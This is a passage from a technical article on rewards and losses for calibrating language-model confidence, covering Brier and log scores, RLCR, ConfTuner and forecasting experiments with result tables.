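| Correctness and Brier, double weight | 65.1% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log | 64.7% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log, weight 0.19 | 65.4% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 53.3% |

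These results fit the theory closely. The log reward hardly affected accuracy on ordinary HotpotQA, where the model was right about 65% of the time, but it ruined accuracy where right answers were less likely. On HotpotQA-Modified, doubling the weight of the Brier score hurt accuracy less than the full-weight log score did, as the doubled Brier score's lower threshold of 50% would suggest. Reducing the weight of the log score removed the problem.

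A reward can train a model badly even if its expected value is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability of being right. Tan and colleagues also tested a hybrid reward that gives q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one. It penalises confident mistakes without limit but never scores a right answer below a wrong one. Even so, accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions was only 33.1%.

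The RLCR reward gives a model little incentive to improve its answers to hard questions. The reward's expected value is p², so replacing an answer that has no chance of being right with one that has a 5% chance adds only 0.0025. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) saw this effect in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, when they trained models to answer questions such as who would become the next prime minister of Ukraine. With the RLCR reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. They then added a second point for each right answer, which changes the expected reward to p + p² and increases the gain from the same improvement to 0.0525. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy rose without worsening the Brier score.

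### Training the confidence token directly

Reinforcement learning is not the only way to use the Brier score. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have the model answer a question and then look at the probabilities it gives to the possible confidence tokens, from 0 to 100. If wᵢ is the probability of token i, their tokenised Brier score is

loss = Σᵢ wᵢ(y − i/100)².

This is the average squared error the model would incur if it drew its stated confidence at random from these probabilities. Over many answers with a probability p of being right, its expected value is

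p(1 − p) + Σᵢ wᵢ(i/100 − p)².

Only the second term depends on the model. It is a weighted average of squared distances from p, so it is smallest when all the weight is on the token nearest to p. If an answer has a 66.7% chance of being right, the model does best by always outputting "67".

Training with cross-entropy, which treats the tokens as ordinary classes, would not achieve this. Suppose a developer used it to teach the model to write "100" after right answers and "0" after wrong ones. If an answer had a probability p = 0.7 of being right, the model would learn to write "100" 70% of the time and "0" otherwise, so its stated confidence would be correct on average but always at one extreme. The tokenised Brier score gives this behaviour an expected loss of 0.42, twice the 0.21 for always writing "70".

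Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA examples, with one response per example. They used tokens from 0 to 100 for Llama and from 0 to 9 for the other two. The table shows ECE before and after training, on HotpotQA and averaged over HotpotQA and four other datasets.

| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | All five, before | All five, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
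| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Training took four minutes, and accuracy stayed close to the original models'. ConfTuner also had a lower average ECE than SaySelf on all three models. But Qwen2.5-7B remained badly overconfident, so here too, a loss with the right minimum did not guarantee good calibration. Llama was less well calibrated when it had to state its confidence before its answer, and its average ECE rose from 0.11 to 0.18.

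If the model chooses from a fixed list of options, its probability for each option can serve as its confidence. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a simple reward for this case. The model draws option a with probability qₐ and earns yₐ − qₐ, where yₐ is 1 if the option is right. Reinforcement learning multiplies this reward by the gradient of log qₐ, so the average update is

Σₐ qₐ × (∇qₐ/qₐ) × (yₐ − qₐ) = Σₐ (yₐ − qₐ)∇qₐ = −½ ∇Σₐ (qₐ − yₐ)²,

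where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. On average, then, the reward produces half the gradient step of the many-class squared error. With a reward of yₐ alone, the model would do best to put all its probability on the likeliest option, however uncertain that option was.

### Forecasting real events

A model that forecasts whether an event will happen can't influence the result, so a proper score is enough without a bonus for correctness. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model with 14 billion weights using −(q − y)² as the reward. In one version, a response with no valid probability received −0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. The model gains nothing by not answering, because an honest forecast has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. *FutureWorld* (2026) used the Brier reward with newly resolved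 events each day, and accuracy generally improved over eight days of training.

The log score works for such events too. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes/no questions generated from news articles, limiting its forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999. They tested it on later questions from the forecasting website Metaculus.

| Model | Brier score | Log score | ECE |
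|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, original | 0.247 | 0.721 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.574 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-235B, original | 0.211 | 0.683 | 0.191 |

The original model did barely better than a constant forecast of 50%, which would score 0.25. After training, it beat a model seven times its size on all three measures. The training labels for how each event turned out came from another language model, so some may be wrong.

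Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, compared the two rewards on the same task. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion weights, to search for news and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. They also tested a detail of the training algorithm, GRPO, which takes the rewards for several responses to the same question, subtracts their average from each and, in its standard form, divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards. The Brier scores below are on the many-class scale from 0 to 2.

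| Reward | Divided by standard deviation | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | 2.005 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | 1.515 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | 2.127 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | 1.542 |

The Brier reward did slightly better on both scores. But the choice of reward mattered far less than the division, which made forecasts too extreme while leaving accuracy about the same.

Suppose, for example, that a yes/no event has a probability of 0.7 and the forecasts in a group are all close to 0.7. Under the Brier reward, the forecast stays there because the less common outcome pushes it harder, which makes up for occurring less often. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two pushes equal, so the forecast drifts towards 1, as under absolute error. The same distortion occurs with the log score. With more than two outcomes, Ye and colleagues show that the division can also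 flatten the forecast or shift probability between outcomes.

Subtracting the average does not change the best forecast, so leaving out the division solves this problem. Damani, Chandak, Tan and Turtel and their colleagues all left it out in their main experiments. Forecasts may still become extreme for other reasons. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that they can approach 0% or 100% after many passes through the same events, and suggests stopping training early.
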